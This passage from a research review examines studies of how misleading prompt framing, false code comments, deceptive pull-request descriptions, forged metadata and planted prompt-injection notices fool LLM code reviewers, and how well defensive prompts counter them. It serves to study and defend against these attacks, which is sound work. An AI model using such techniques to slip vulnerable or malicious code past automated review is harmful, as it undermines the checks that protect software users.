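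Another general approach is to let the model express uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the option of answering "I don't know". GPT-3.5 used it for 83% of the altered functions, which cut the attack's success rate to 6.4%, but it also used it for 28% of the clean ones. GPT-4 never used it, and the attack still succeeded 22% of the time. Asking for a confidence score didn't help either. The score sometimes changed while the answer stayed the same, and it sometimes remained high while the answers varied.

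GPT-4's behaviour suggests one reason a general warning can fail. Such a warning is most useful if the model has some sign of which parts of the code it may have misread. Without that sign, a model that has misread the code has no particular reason to check the line that matters, and the operator usually can't point to that line either.

### Later tests

Few studies have followed up on this directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) tested a related defence called guided prompting, which tells a model to ignore manipulated parts of its input. One of its tests used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, so the model had to write code from a tampered request. Judging tampered code is a different task, so success on this test would not show that guided prompting helps with it.

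Newer models make the missing test more important. Bernstein and colleagues report that, without a warning, three more advanced models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correctly read most of the altered routines that had fooled the earlier ones. Against those routines, switching models worked where the warning had not. The advantage shrank when stronger reasoning models generated the routines, which, according to the slides, cut the accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude 4 model from 97.8% on clean code to 29.0%.

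According to the slides, neither reasoning models nor robust prompts provide a reliable defence, but the experiments tested the two only separately. A reasoning model might make better use of a warning, because it has room to trace a suspicious routine in full. The warning might also add nothing, if the model already checks everything it can. An operator choosing a prompt for a current reviewer would need to know which is true, and the tests on GPT-4o and its contemporaries can't show that.

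## How far do comments and descriptions sway a model's verdict?

Estimates range from a near-total effect to none. A single sentence in the prompt took GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from flagging almost every vulnerable file to flagging almost none. False comments in the code barely changed the average detection rate of eight other models. The tests used different models, but they also differed in where the misleading text appeared, what the model was asked to do and how its answers were scored.

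### One sentence in the prompt

The most controlled evidence comes from a framing study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which tested six models. An earlier version, *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), tested four. Both use 497 real source files in C, PHP and JavaScript, of which 247 contain a known vulnerability and 250 are versions in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries across the six models. Half of the files are longer than about 700 lines, and the typical fix changed only five, so the vulnerable and fixed versions of a file look very similar.

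Only the opening sentence of the prompt varied. The neutral version asked for a security review. Two versions suggested a flaw; one raised it as a possibility, and the other asserted that the code had a particular type of vulnerability. The last two suggested that the code was safe. In the weaker one, the user said they believed the code was secure and asked the model to check. In the stronger one, the user said the code had already passed a review for that type of vulnerability and asked the model to confirm this.

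Under the stronger reassurance, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. These drops correspond to attack success rates of at least 96% and 7%. The earlier version also has results for three other models, and for all four the researchers checked by hand whether each flag identified the actual vulnerability.

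| Model | Flagged, neutral prompt | Flagged, weaker reassurance | Flagged, stronger reassurance | Actual flaw named, neutral prompt | Actual flaw named, stronger reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

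DeepSeek V3 stopped flagging 43% of the vulnerable files, but the last two columns show that the share in which it named the actual flaw fell by less than 4 points. Most of the flags that disappeared had pointed to something else. One reason may be that the stronger reassurance mentioned a single type of vulnerability, which narrowed the question. A model that then stopped reporting other kinds of problem was arguably answering the question as asked. This does not explain the results for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also stopped naming most of the flaws they had identified correctly.

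Asserting that sound code was vulnerable had a much smaller effect, raising the false-positive rate by between 0.8 and 13.6 points. Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models err mainly in the more dangerous direction, which is missing vulnerabilities. Three of the four models already flagged more than 92% of the fixed files under the neutral prompt, so their rates had little room to rise and the comparison is not very informative for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku started lower, and its false-positive rate rose from 68.4% to 82.0%, while reassurance cut its detection rate by 60 points, so the asymmetry seems real for that model at least. Oddly, when the user said only that there might be a problem, Haiku flagged 43.2% of the fixed files, far fewer than with no suggestion.

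### Did the model get worse at telling the files apart?

A fall in the detection rate can reflect worse discrimination or only a greater reluctance to flag anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology and engineering, separates the two with a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The normal quantile function, z, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. One can picture the model as giving every file a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. If the scores of vulnerable and sound files form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes the percentage of each kind of file that the model flags, but not d′. A d′ of 0 means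 the model cannot distinguish vulnerable files from sound ones.

Before any attack, the imaginary detector from the table of invented counts has a d′ of 1.68 without its defensive prompt and 1.30 with it. For GPT-4o-mini, the calculation looks like this:

| Framing | Detection rate | z | False-positive rate | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 97.2% | 1.91 | 96.8% | 1.85 | 0.06 |
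| Stronger reassurance | 3.6% | −1.80 | 2.0% | −2.05 | 0.25 |

Both values of d′ are close to zero, so GPT-4o-mini could hardly tell vulnerable files from sound ones in either case. But its threshold moved by about 3.8 standard deviations, and it went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none. The small rise in d′ is not evidence that reassurance helped, because the second value depends on nine flagged vulnerable files and five flagged sound ones, and four more flags on sound files would have erased the rise.

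The neutral detection rate of 97.2% is therefore very weak evidence of the model's skill. The other models in the earlier version were not much better under the neutral prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a d′ of 0, and DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had about 0.2. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 0.5, still far below the imaginary detector.

Every fixed file counts as sound in these figures, although 25% of the alerts that Alexopoulos and colleagues sampled on such files pointed to a real, unrelated bug. The same bug will usually be in the vulnerable version too, because a five-line fix leaves most of the file unchanged. A model that finds that bug and flags both versions is right both times, but the pair adds nothing to its d′. Here d′ measures whether the model detects one particular repair, which is a narrower skill than finding bugs.

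The yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the explanation, which developers often need. GPT-4o-mini named the actual flaw in 77 of the 247 vulnerable files under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 after the reassurance. Someone who read every explanation would have lost 69 real findings, even though d′ shows no loss. But they would have had to pick those findings out of 482 alerts, most of which were wrong or about something else.

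### False comments in the code

In the framing study, the misleading sentence came from the user. An attacker who contributes code usually can't write the reviewer's prompt but can write comments. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested that case on 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. Each program came in several versions that differed only in their comments. The main test compared a version without comments to one with comments designed to stop the model from reporting the vulnerability, for instance by claiming an earlier security review or a protection outside the file. The prompt was an ordinary request to find vulnerabilities.

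"Lost" in the table means that a model found the flaw without comments and missed it with them, and "gained" means the reverse.

| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, false comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
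| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

No model's change was statistically significant, but the test could have missed a loss of 5 points in any one model, which Thornton considers the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Five lost detections with none gained would give a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

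The eight models' combined results are more convincing than their individual ones. In 773 comparisons, the comments led to 48 lost detections and 53 new ones. A rough 95% interval for the average effect is a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 3, although the true interval is wider because all the models judged the same 100 programs. These results rule out a large average effect like the one reassurance had on GPT-4o-mini.

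The bottom row also shows how an attack success rate can mislead. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost 12 of its 53 detections, an attack success rate of 23%, while its overall detection rate went up. Either the comments changed its answers in both directions, or its answers vary from run to run. Thornton ran each case only once, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the test without comments would show how often the answers change without them.

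Three elaborate kinds of comment, which cited made-up formal approvals, buried the dangerous part in detail or cited real standards, misled the models no more than simpler comments did. However, Thornton tried them only on the first 30 programs, which happened to be easy. Without comments, the five commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in those programs, compared with 90.5% in the other 70. A moderately effective attack can be hard to detect on programs that the models almost never get wrong.

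Less conspicuous comments that misdescribed the code, for example by attributing a safe technique to a line that did not use it, were slightly more effective at misleading models. All five commercial models detected fewer flaws with such comments than with none, though by only about 1 to 4 points. This is at most weak support for the general idea that a false comment works best when it resembles an ordinary one.

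The scoring is the weakest part of the study. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability, so an answer that mentioned the vulnerability only to dismiss it could count as a success. This bias can differ between code with and without comments, although Thornton argues that it cancels out because the same keywords apply to both. A false comment can itself contain the keyword, and a model can repeat it, but code without comments gives the model no comment to repeat. In a manual check, one of 14 answers to the elaborate comments repeated a keyword in this way. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 20%, so the scoring could hide a modest effect.

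The test also included no sound code, so nobody can calculate d′ from these results. Thornton, a cybersecurity professional, wrote all the programs and lists no affiliation except an email address at perfecxion.ai.

### Descriptions of a proposed change

An attacker who proposes a code change also writes its title and description. Mitropoulos and colleagues tested whether a misleading description could sway GitHub Copilot. They used 34 changes, each of which put a known vulnerability back into a file but was described as a security improvement. Copilot recommended accepting 6 of the changes, gave a mixed answer on another 6 and rejected 22. The researchers count the mixed answers as successes for the attacker, which gives a success rate of 35%. Counting only clear approvals gives 18%.

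All four models in the earlier version had missed the 34 vulnerabilities under the stronger reassurance. Most were subtle, such as a missing check at the edge of a permitted range. Copilot still caught almost two thirds of them. It had an important advantage, because a pull request shows exactly which lines changed, while the models in the framing study had to search whole files.

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested the same situation on a much larger scale. They reversed 150 real security fixes, so that each change brought back the old vulnerability. Two language models then wrote a title and description for each change in 15 styles, which made 2,250 pull requests. Some descriptions presented the change as a bug fix, some claimed that the team had already approved it, and others appealed to urgency. The reviewers could read the project's files and search its code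 before deciding. Their prompt told them to review the pull request and did not mention security.

To save money and focus on difficult cases, Melo and colleagues first gave all 2,250 to two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. They then tested eight models on the 1,062 that at least one of the two had approved.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rejected roughly 70% or more of the code changes under every style of description. The other five models did much worse. When the description claimed that the change had already been approved or was needed for compatibility with other software, weaker models rejected fewer than 35%. Different models were weakest against different styles. Emotional pressure cut the rejection rate of xAI's Grok Code Fast to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash still rejected 80% and tended to reason for longer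 when the language was urgent.

The best explanation for the pattern is that claims the model could not check misled it more often. If a description mentioned new tests and the change contained none, GPT-5.4-nano often noticed and rejected the change. When the description instead claimed that colleagues had approved the change in an earlier discussion, the model had no way to check this and accepted the same code. GLM-5 also did worst against claims of prior approval. When the changes it had accepted with such claims came with a different description, it rejected more than 80% of them.

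Claims about the rest of the project fall in between. For example, the description might say that a deleted check was redundant because another function already performed it. The reviewers had the tools to look for that function, but the weaker ones often repeated the explanation and approved the change without looking. They could often identify the deleted check, so difficulty reading code was only part of their problem.

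A model can resist a deceptive description without calling it deceptive. Claude Opus 4.7 described the pull request as manipulative or fabricated in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% but was about as hard to fool, because it investigated more thoroughly and often rejected a change simply because the description didn't match the code.

Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano have low rejection rates partly because of how the pull requests were selected. Every retained pull request had already fooled at least one of the two models, so in that first round their rejection rates can't have averaged more than 50% on the final set. The selection also distorts the comparison between styles. Where a style was easy to see through, the changes that survived were probably those with the least obvious flaws, so the true gap between weak and strong styles may be larger than the results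 suggest.

The test included no version with a plain, honest description, so it can show that one false story works better than another, but not how much worse a model does with a false story than with none. It also included no harmless pull requests, so a model that rejected everything would come first, and the lead of the strongest models could partly reflect a general reluctance to approve. Their explanations make it unlikely that this reluctance explains the whole lead. For SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker tamper with database commands, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the security problem as their reason in more than 80% of cases.

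One of the researchers works at Databricks and another at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the seller of a competing reviewer, Copilot. They did not include Copilot in their comparison.

### The amount of surrounding text

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) began with a script that the company's security researchers found in March 2026 on Workers, its service for running customers' programs. The script contained thousands of lines of notices, addressed to AI systems, claiming that the code was safe. The notices were partly false statements and partly prompt injection.

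The researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts that they already knew to be malicious or abusive, and asked seven models for verdicts in 18,400 calls. They identify the models only as "frontier" or "non-frontier". One of the non-frontier models was the easiest to fool. Adding between 1 and 20 notices cut its detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 notices, several models instead flagged more of the scripts. Another non-frontier model flagged 91% of them, and the detection rate of one of the frontier models rose from 67% to 76%.

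Cloudflare concludes that the proportion of notices matters more than their number. When notices made up less than 1% of the file, the models detected 53.3% of the scripts on average, compared with 67.3% without any. When they made up more than 25%, detection reached 99%.

File size may explain much of this. With or without notices, the models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes. Twenty notices make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with less than 1% contains more of the large files, which the models usually miss, and the group with more than 25% contains more of the small files, which they usually catch. The 67.3% is an average over all the scripts, so it is not a fair baseline for either group. A better test would compare the same files with and without notices. In one size group where Cloudflare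 gives that comparison, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 points.

The size effect is large enough to take seriously, but not all of it is misjudgment. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' input limits, which may have removed the malicious part from some of them. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit when it was surrounded by thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries. Most of those lines made no claim about safety, so their effect is closer to distraction than to framing.

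As in the tests by Thornton and by Melo and colleagues, every sample was bad, so the results can't show whether a model was detecting bad code or was suspicious of all code. One model's flagging rate rose by 14 points when the notices were in Russian, and others reacted to Chinese or Arabic. This test counts that rise as an improvement, but the same reaction could cause false alarms on harmless code by Russian-speaking programmers.

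With 1,000 or more notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. As with GuardBreaker, the surrounding software then determines whether the file gets through. Cloudflare, which sells security services, used scripts from its own platform and models hosted within its own systems, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

### Why the results disagree

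The tests share a general question, but they have little else in common.

| Study | Where the misleading text stood | What the model had to do | Code | Sound code included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitropoulos and colleagues, framing study | User's prompt | Find vulnerabilities | Real files, median 707 lines | Yes |
| Thornton | Comments | Find vulnerabilities | Programs written for the test, typically 15–60 lines | No |
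| Melo and colleagues | Title and description | Approve or reject a change | Changes to real projects | No |
| Cloudflare | Notices in comments | Identify malicious or abusive scripts | Real scripts, some over 3 megabytes | No |

Much of the contrast between the first two rows probably comes from where the text appears. Developers train models to take the user's statements seriously, and a user who says that a file has passed review is normally telling the truth. A comment in the file has less authority. GPT-4o-mini's collapse is therefore weak evidence of what a contributor could achieve with a comment. It is better evidence of what can happen when operators write reassuring prompts or use software that copies a contributor's description into the instructions.

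The task may explain why descriptions worked so well against the weaker models that Melo and colleagues tested. Place alone can't, since the descriptions also came from the contributor. Thornton asked for vulnerabilities, and an earlier approval has no bearing on whether a line is vulnerable. Melo and colleagues didn't mention security and asked whether to merge a change. The contributor's reasons are legitimate evidence for that decision, and human reviewers rely on them too. For example, a contributor may say that a deleted check was redundant and be right. Thornton's false comments also included claims that a model couldn't verify, such as claims of protections outside the file, and they had little effect. An unverifiable claim seems to do more damage when the task gives the model a reason to consider it.

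Comments and descriptions also have more influence when the correct verdict isn't clear from the code alone. Thornton's programs were short, and conventional analysis tools could detect the flaw in every one. When a flaw is that visible, a comment can change the verdict only if the model disregards something it recognises. The flaws that all four models missed in the framing study were mostly missing checks whose importance depended on the rest of the program. Even in Thornton's test, the false comment that misled the most models, three, accompanied a complicated authorisation process in Java.

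Models differ in how easily they are swayed, but weaker reviewers are not always easier to mislead. In both the framing study and Sevra-Bench, the most capable models were the hardest to sway. But the weakest model Thornton tested, which missed almost half the flaws without any comments, showed no net loss when false comments were added.

All of these attacks were fixed, so a null result like Thornton's applies only to the comments tested. Separating the remaining explanations would require testing the same models on the same code, with the same false claim placed in the prompt, in a comment or in a description. The test set would also need sound code and a version with no claim. The framing study came closest to this design, but it covered only claims in the prompt.

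## Does telling the model to distrust claims or reason more carefully help?

Telling models to disregard comments and descriptions made most of those tested harder to fool with fixed attacks. But several were still easy to fool, and one became easier to fool. General instructions to be careful did almost nothing, and the evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed.

### Telling Copilot to ignore the description

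In the first version of the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, from March 2026, GitHub Copilot failed to reject 12 of the 34 vulnerable changes described as security improvements. Mitropoulos and colleagues then repeated the request for those 12 in new chats, telling Copilot to disregard the title, description and commit messages and analyse only the changed lines. Copilot rejected all 12.

They conclude that the descriptions, not the difficulty of the code, had caused the misses. However, they retested only the 12 changes that Copilot had missed. Copilot's answers can vary from one chat to the next, so it might have rejected some of these on a second try without the instruction. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Copilot's rejection rate across all 34 changes was 65%. If it had the same chance of rejecting each of the 12 on a second try without the instruction, it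 would reject all of them only about once in 200 attempts.

The test contained no harmless changes, so it is less clear whether the instruction improved Copilot's judgement or just made it stricter. A reviewer that has to ignore the description may well reject a sound change, such as the deletion of a check that really was redundant. Mitropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions often provide essential context, and that a user would have to suspect an attack before adding the instruction. They didn't test the instruction on the 22 changes that Copilot had already rejected, where it could only have made the result worse.

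With Claude Code, they tested the instruction only after removing the description of the change altogether. Claude Code still failed to reject five of 16 changes, and adding the instruction led it to reject four of those five. The input still included commit messages and code comments, and some of the reviews referred to them even though the prompt said to disregard them. The instruction evidently changed the verdicts without making the model ignore the text completely.

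### Two rules on eight models

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They simulated a review tool and gave it functions from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ code that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The attack surrounded a vulnerable function with forged metadata that made the change look trustworthy and routine. The attack was fixed, since the researchers did not tune the metadata to any model and the simulated attacker never saw the tool's verdicts.

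They tried two defensive prompts. The short rule told the model to judge only the code's logic and not to let metadata, comments or other context influence its judgment. The detailed rule listed the kinds of text to distrust, explained that the person submitting the code had written all of them, and told the model not to infer safety from any of them. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the open-source review tool PR-Agent already uses a similar rule, telling its model that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable, but leaves them in the prompt.

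The table gives the attack success rate for each model.

| Model | No defence | Short rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
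| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |

The average fell from 68% without a defence to 59% with the short rule and 44% with the detailed one. The detailed rule removed most of the effect for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of what remained may be ordinary variation between runs. The five open models were still easy to fool, and neither rule made much difference for Llama 4 Maverick.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences are insufficient, which is right for the open models. But a rule that spelled out which text to distrust, and why, worked better than the short rule on six of the eight models, in some cases by more than 20 points. Testing only the short rule would therefore have underestimated how much a prompt can help.

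The rules may have fallen short partly because they mainly address false claims. Shahriar and colleagues also tested each part of the attack separately. The most effective part on all eight models was a general remark about the downsides of false alarms. The remark was true and did not mention the code. A model can follow a rule against believing the contributor and still take such a remark as guidance on how strict to be.

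Unusually, both rules made the attack more successful on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without them, the full attack had worked less well on this model than any of its parts did alone. Perhaps the model treated so many reassuring signals together as a sign of deception, and the rules removed that warning by telling it to ignore them. Shahriar and colleagues did not test this explanation and suggest only that combining the signals dilutes their influence on Claude.

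The study tested the rules only on vulnerable functions under attack, so we don't know how many repaired functions the models would have flagged with the same rules. The lower attack success rates could partly reflect the models becoming more likely to flag any code. Another part of the study makes this plausible.

### Does suspicion improve discrimination?

In their main experiment, Shahriar and colleagues left the code unchanged and varied one or two sentences in the prompt. Some prompts were reassuring and others raised suspicion, for example by saying that a newly hired junior developer had written the function. Each model judged 435 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the published rates.

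| Suspicion-raising context | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral prompt) | 69% | 65% |
| Reminder that a missed flaw can lead to a breach | 69% | 66% |
| An earlier automated analysis marked the code as vulnerable | 74% | 70% |
| A junior developer wrote the code | 76% | 73% |
| Request to find violations of secure coding guidelines | 85% | 85% |

Where suspicion had any effect, it produced more alerts on both sound and vulnerable code. The request to find violations raised the detection rate but left the models unable to distinguish vulnerable functions from sound ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced d′ from about 0.27 to about 0.05. Across all the contexts, reassuring and suspicious, a 10-point difference in the detection rate came with an almost exactly 10-point difference in the false-positive rate.

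GPT-5.2's explanations also show that counting correct verdicts can overstate how much a prompt helps. Attributing the code to a security expert, which should have been reassuring, made the model flag more functions. Of nine vulnerable functions that it flagged only with this attribution, it fully identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and named a wrong problem in the other five. In one of them, the program could crash because it assumed that certain names in its input were unique, but the model reported a memory-handling error that did not exist. These are only nine cases from one model.

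Making a model suspicious doesn't reliably make it raise more alerts. When the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, GPT-5.2's detection rate dropped by 9 points. Shahriar and colleagues think the model distrusted the verdict because it was stated explicitly.

These results may not hold for better detectors, because the models tested could barely tell the two kinds of function apart under the neutral prompt and so had little of that ability to lose. Some of the extra alerts may also have been correct, as in the framing study, or have pointed to real breaches of a coding guideline. The one clear exception was Mistral, whose false-positive rate fell by 13 points with the reminder about breaches, while its detection rate fell by only 1. But this was a single favourable result among many combinations of model and context, and the same reminder made Claude detect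 fewer flaws and raise more false alarms.

### Warnings that the model can check

Models seem to handle statements they can look up in the code, such as that a particular check is missing, better than statements about a junior developer's inexperience. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built a static analyser, a conventional program that examines code without running it, and gave language models its notes along with functions from PrimeVul. Some notes were true, and others falsely listed a missing check as present or an existing check as missing.

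False assurances lowered the detection rate by 11 points for DeepSeek's chat model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False warnings about repaired functions never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. The models' answers also contradicted false warnings far more often than false assurances.

This does not fit the idea that context only makes a model more or less willing to flag code, which Liu and Gao argue would have moved verdicts about equally in both directions. Because part of the difference could still come from the models' high starting rates, as in the framing study, they measured how far each false note moved the verdict towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. The gap between assurances and warnings remained, and appeared again in a replication on seven new models.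 Liu and Gao acknowledge that its size still depends on how far each model's verdicts can move in either direction.

Liu and Gao tried telling the model to check assurances as well, using a prompt that presented each one as a claim to verify. This produced a gain of 18 points on the first set of functions, the best of their instructions, but the gain did not replicate on held-out functions. They tried eight ways of presenting the notes, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. Checking each note in a separate call to the model worked better, but that changes the system and not just the prompt.

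Liu and Gao's prompt appeared highly effective on their first set, but the result did not replicate. That is a reason for caution about the other prompts too. Mitropoulos and colleagues tried their instruction once on each of 12 changes, and Shahriar and colleagues tested their two rules on one collection of functions.

### Asking for care

"More reasoning" can mean a request to be careful, a prescribed order of steps, or a model trained to reason at length. A request for care is the easiest to use, but general requests have helped least. The warning about familiar pattern attacks, which ended with an instruction to examine all code critically, left accuracy on altered programs at 16.7%. The reminder that a missed flaw can lead to a breach changed the average detection rate on PrimeVul by about a quarter of a point.

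Telling the model what to examine can help much more, at least when the task is writing code. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) damaged standard programming exercises by adding misleading comments or hints, or by deleting information that the solution needed. They gave 1,800 of these exercises to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. The instruction raised the average rate at which models reported the fault from 28% to 65%. All 15 models improved, and GPT-4.1 went from 23% to 81%.

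The models seem to have done little extra work on damaged exercises unless the prompt told them to check the premises. GPT-4.1's answers averaged 295 tokens on intact exercises, 314 on damaged ones, and 554 on damaged ones when the prompt included that instruction. For most of the other models, too, the instruction lengthened answers considerably more than the damage did.

The instruction may have helped partly by making objections part of the task. A model asked to write a program will usually write one, even if it has noticed something wrong with the request. A model reviewing code is already expected to point out problems, so the same instruction would probably help less there.

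The exercises also differ from deceptive code inputs. In two of the three kinds of damage, Li and colleagues removed information instead of adding a false claim, and a gap in a short exercise is easier to notice than a plausible lie about a long file. They did not test the instruction on intact exercises, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have reported faults that weren't there. It is good evidence that models can check more than they do by default, but it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer's verdicts would improve.

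### Prescribing the steps

A prompt can also tell the model how to proceed, for example to work through a program line by line. This helps when each step follows from the code. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, DeepSeek's chat model had to predict the output of short Python programs. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy from 88% to 98% on one set of 50 programs, and from 89% to 100% on another set of 85.

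They also checked 1,257 individual statements from the model's reasoning. None of the 337 statements about program structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values that depend on a particular run, such as the length of a string or the number of times a loop repeats.

Nobody had tampered with these programs, however. In tests by Bernstein and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not protect models from altered routines. It helps against a familiar pattern attack only if the model reads the altered detail in one of the steps.

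Liu and Gao then tried several procedures for finding vulnerabilities, using 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A pair counted as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly, so guessing by coin toss would get 7.5 pairs right on average.

| Procedure | Pairs judged correctly (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step audit | 10 |
| Audit with true facts from the static analyser | 11 |
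| The same facts as a checklist to work through | 5–6 |
| Request to revisit the verdict in light of the concerns | 9 |

The drawback of the checklist was that the model called more functions safe once it had worked through every item. When asked to revisit its verdicts, the model changed seven, and five of those changes turned a correct judgement of a repaired function into a false alarm. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

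This was a pilot on one model. The difference between 9 and 10 pairs means nothing, and even the drop to 5 or 6 could be partly chance. The answers themselves are more informative. Liu and Gao found that the model's individual statements about the code were almost always correct, and that it went wrong by overlooking something or drawing the wrong conclusion. Sometimes it gave up a correct judgement because a note seemed to contradict it. A prompt that makes the model read each line more accurately doesn't address any of these errors.

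The order of the steps may matter more than their number. Liu and Gao mention a study of code smells (signs of poor design, such as an overlong function) in which models adopted a false premise from the prompt unless they had to reason from the evidence first. Wu and Nita-Rotaru applied the same idea by having their detector reach a verdict from the code alone before any revision. This seems sensible for false claims because the model must commit to some evidence before it answers, although the claim can still influence which evidence it picks.

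The answer format can make any such procedure less effective. In their experiments with context, Shahriar and colleagues told the models not to explain their thinking and limited each explanation to ten words. They acknowledge that the limit may have constrained the models' reasoning. Their results may therefore overstate how much context sways a model that writes out its analysis before giving a verdict.

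### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem at length without being told to. Bernstein and colleagues left them out of their main experiment because they assumed that anyone analysing code in bulk would avoid the extra time and cost. In a later test, which was only exploratory, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read most of the altered routines correctly.

A few routines still worked as attacks. Bernstein and colleagues describe one in detail, a standard method for raising numbers to a power that was altered slightly so that its result changes only when an optional setting is missing. When they built this routine into a full familiar pattern attack, average accuracy fell from 100% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 20%, and Claude Opus 4.1 got every answer wrong.

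The 13% comes from one routine that the researchers chose because it still misled the models, so it doesn't estimate how often reasoning models misread altered code and can't be compared with the 16.7% that the older models scored across ten routines. The test does show that a small change can make a reasoning model fail almost completely. The same rewrite did not mislead the models when Bernstein and colleagues tried it by hand in other functions, so the models could apparently interpret that kind of expression. This makes abstraction bias a plausible explanation, but the researchers tried only a few variations.

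Reasoning models also don't necessarily check the claims they are given. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini reported only 16% and 12% of the faulty premises on their own, fewer than its non-reasoning models GPT-4o (26%) and GPT-4.1 (23%). When instructed to check the premises, o3-mini and o4-mini reported 68% and 71%.

DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. R1, which the company trained to reason, reported 57% of the faults without being asked, compared with 43% for its ordinary model, V3. R1 also wrote more than three times as much on intact exercises (1,756 tokens to V3's 512). Training to reason may therefore help a model notice false premises, but not in every case, and an operator pays for the longer reasoning even when the code is intact.

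Gemini 2.5 Pro's results depended heavily on the type of attack. It read most of the altered routines correctly, and in Thornton's test its detection rate was the same with and without false comments. Yet the forged metadata in the simulated review tool made it miss 45% of the vulnerabilities it had found before. A model can therefore be good at tracing code and still give a description too much weight. The detailed rule, which specified what to distrust, cut the miss rate to 6%, the lowest that any model reached in that test, although nobody had adapted the attack to the rule.

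## What happens when the attacker adapts to the prompt?

The detailed rule that cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's miss rate to 6% faced only forged metadata that nobody had revised. An attacker who knows about the rule can still submit that metadata if nothing better turns up, so the best attack open to such an attacker is at least as strong as the fixed one. In symbols, let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against a defensive prompt d, and let A be the set of attacks that the attacker is able to make. If A includes the fixed attack a₀, then

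max s(a, d) ≥ s(a₀, d),

where the maximum runs over all attacks in A.

The success rate of a fixed attack is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, but an operator who relies on the prompt needs an upper limit. An adaptive test usually raises the lower limit, but it can't establish an upper one because no search covers every possible attack. A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence against a prompt than a failed attack is for it.

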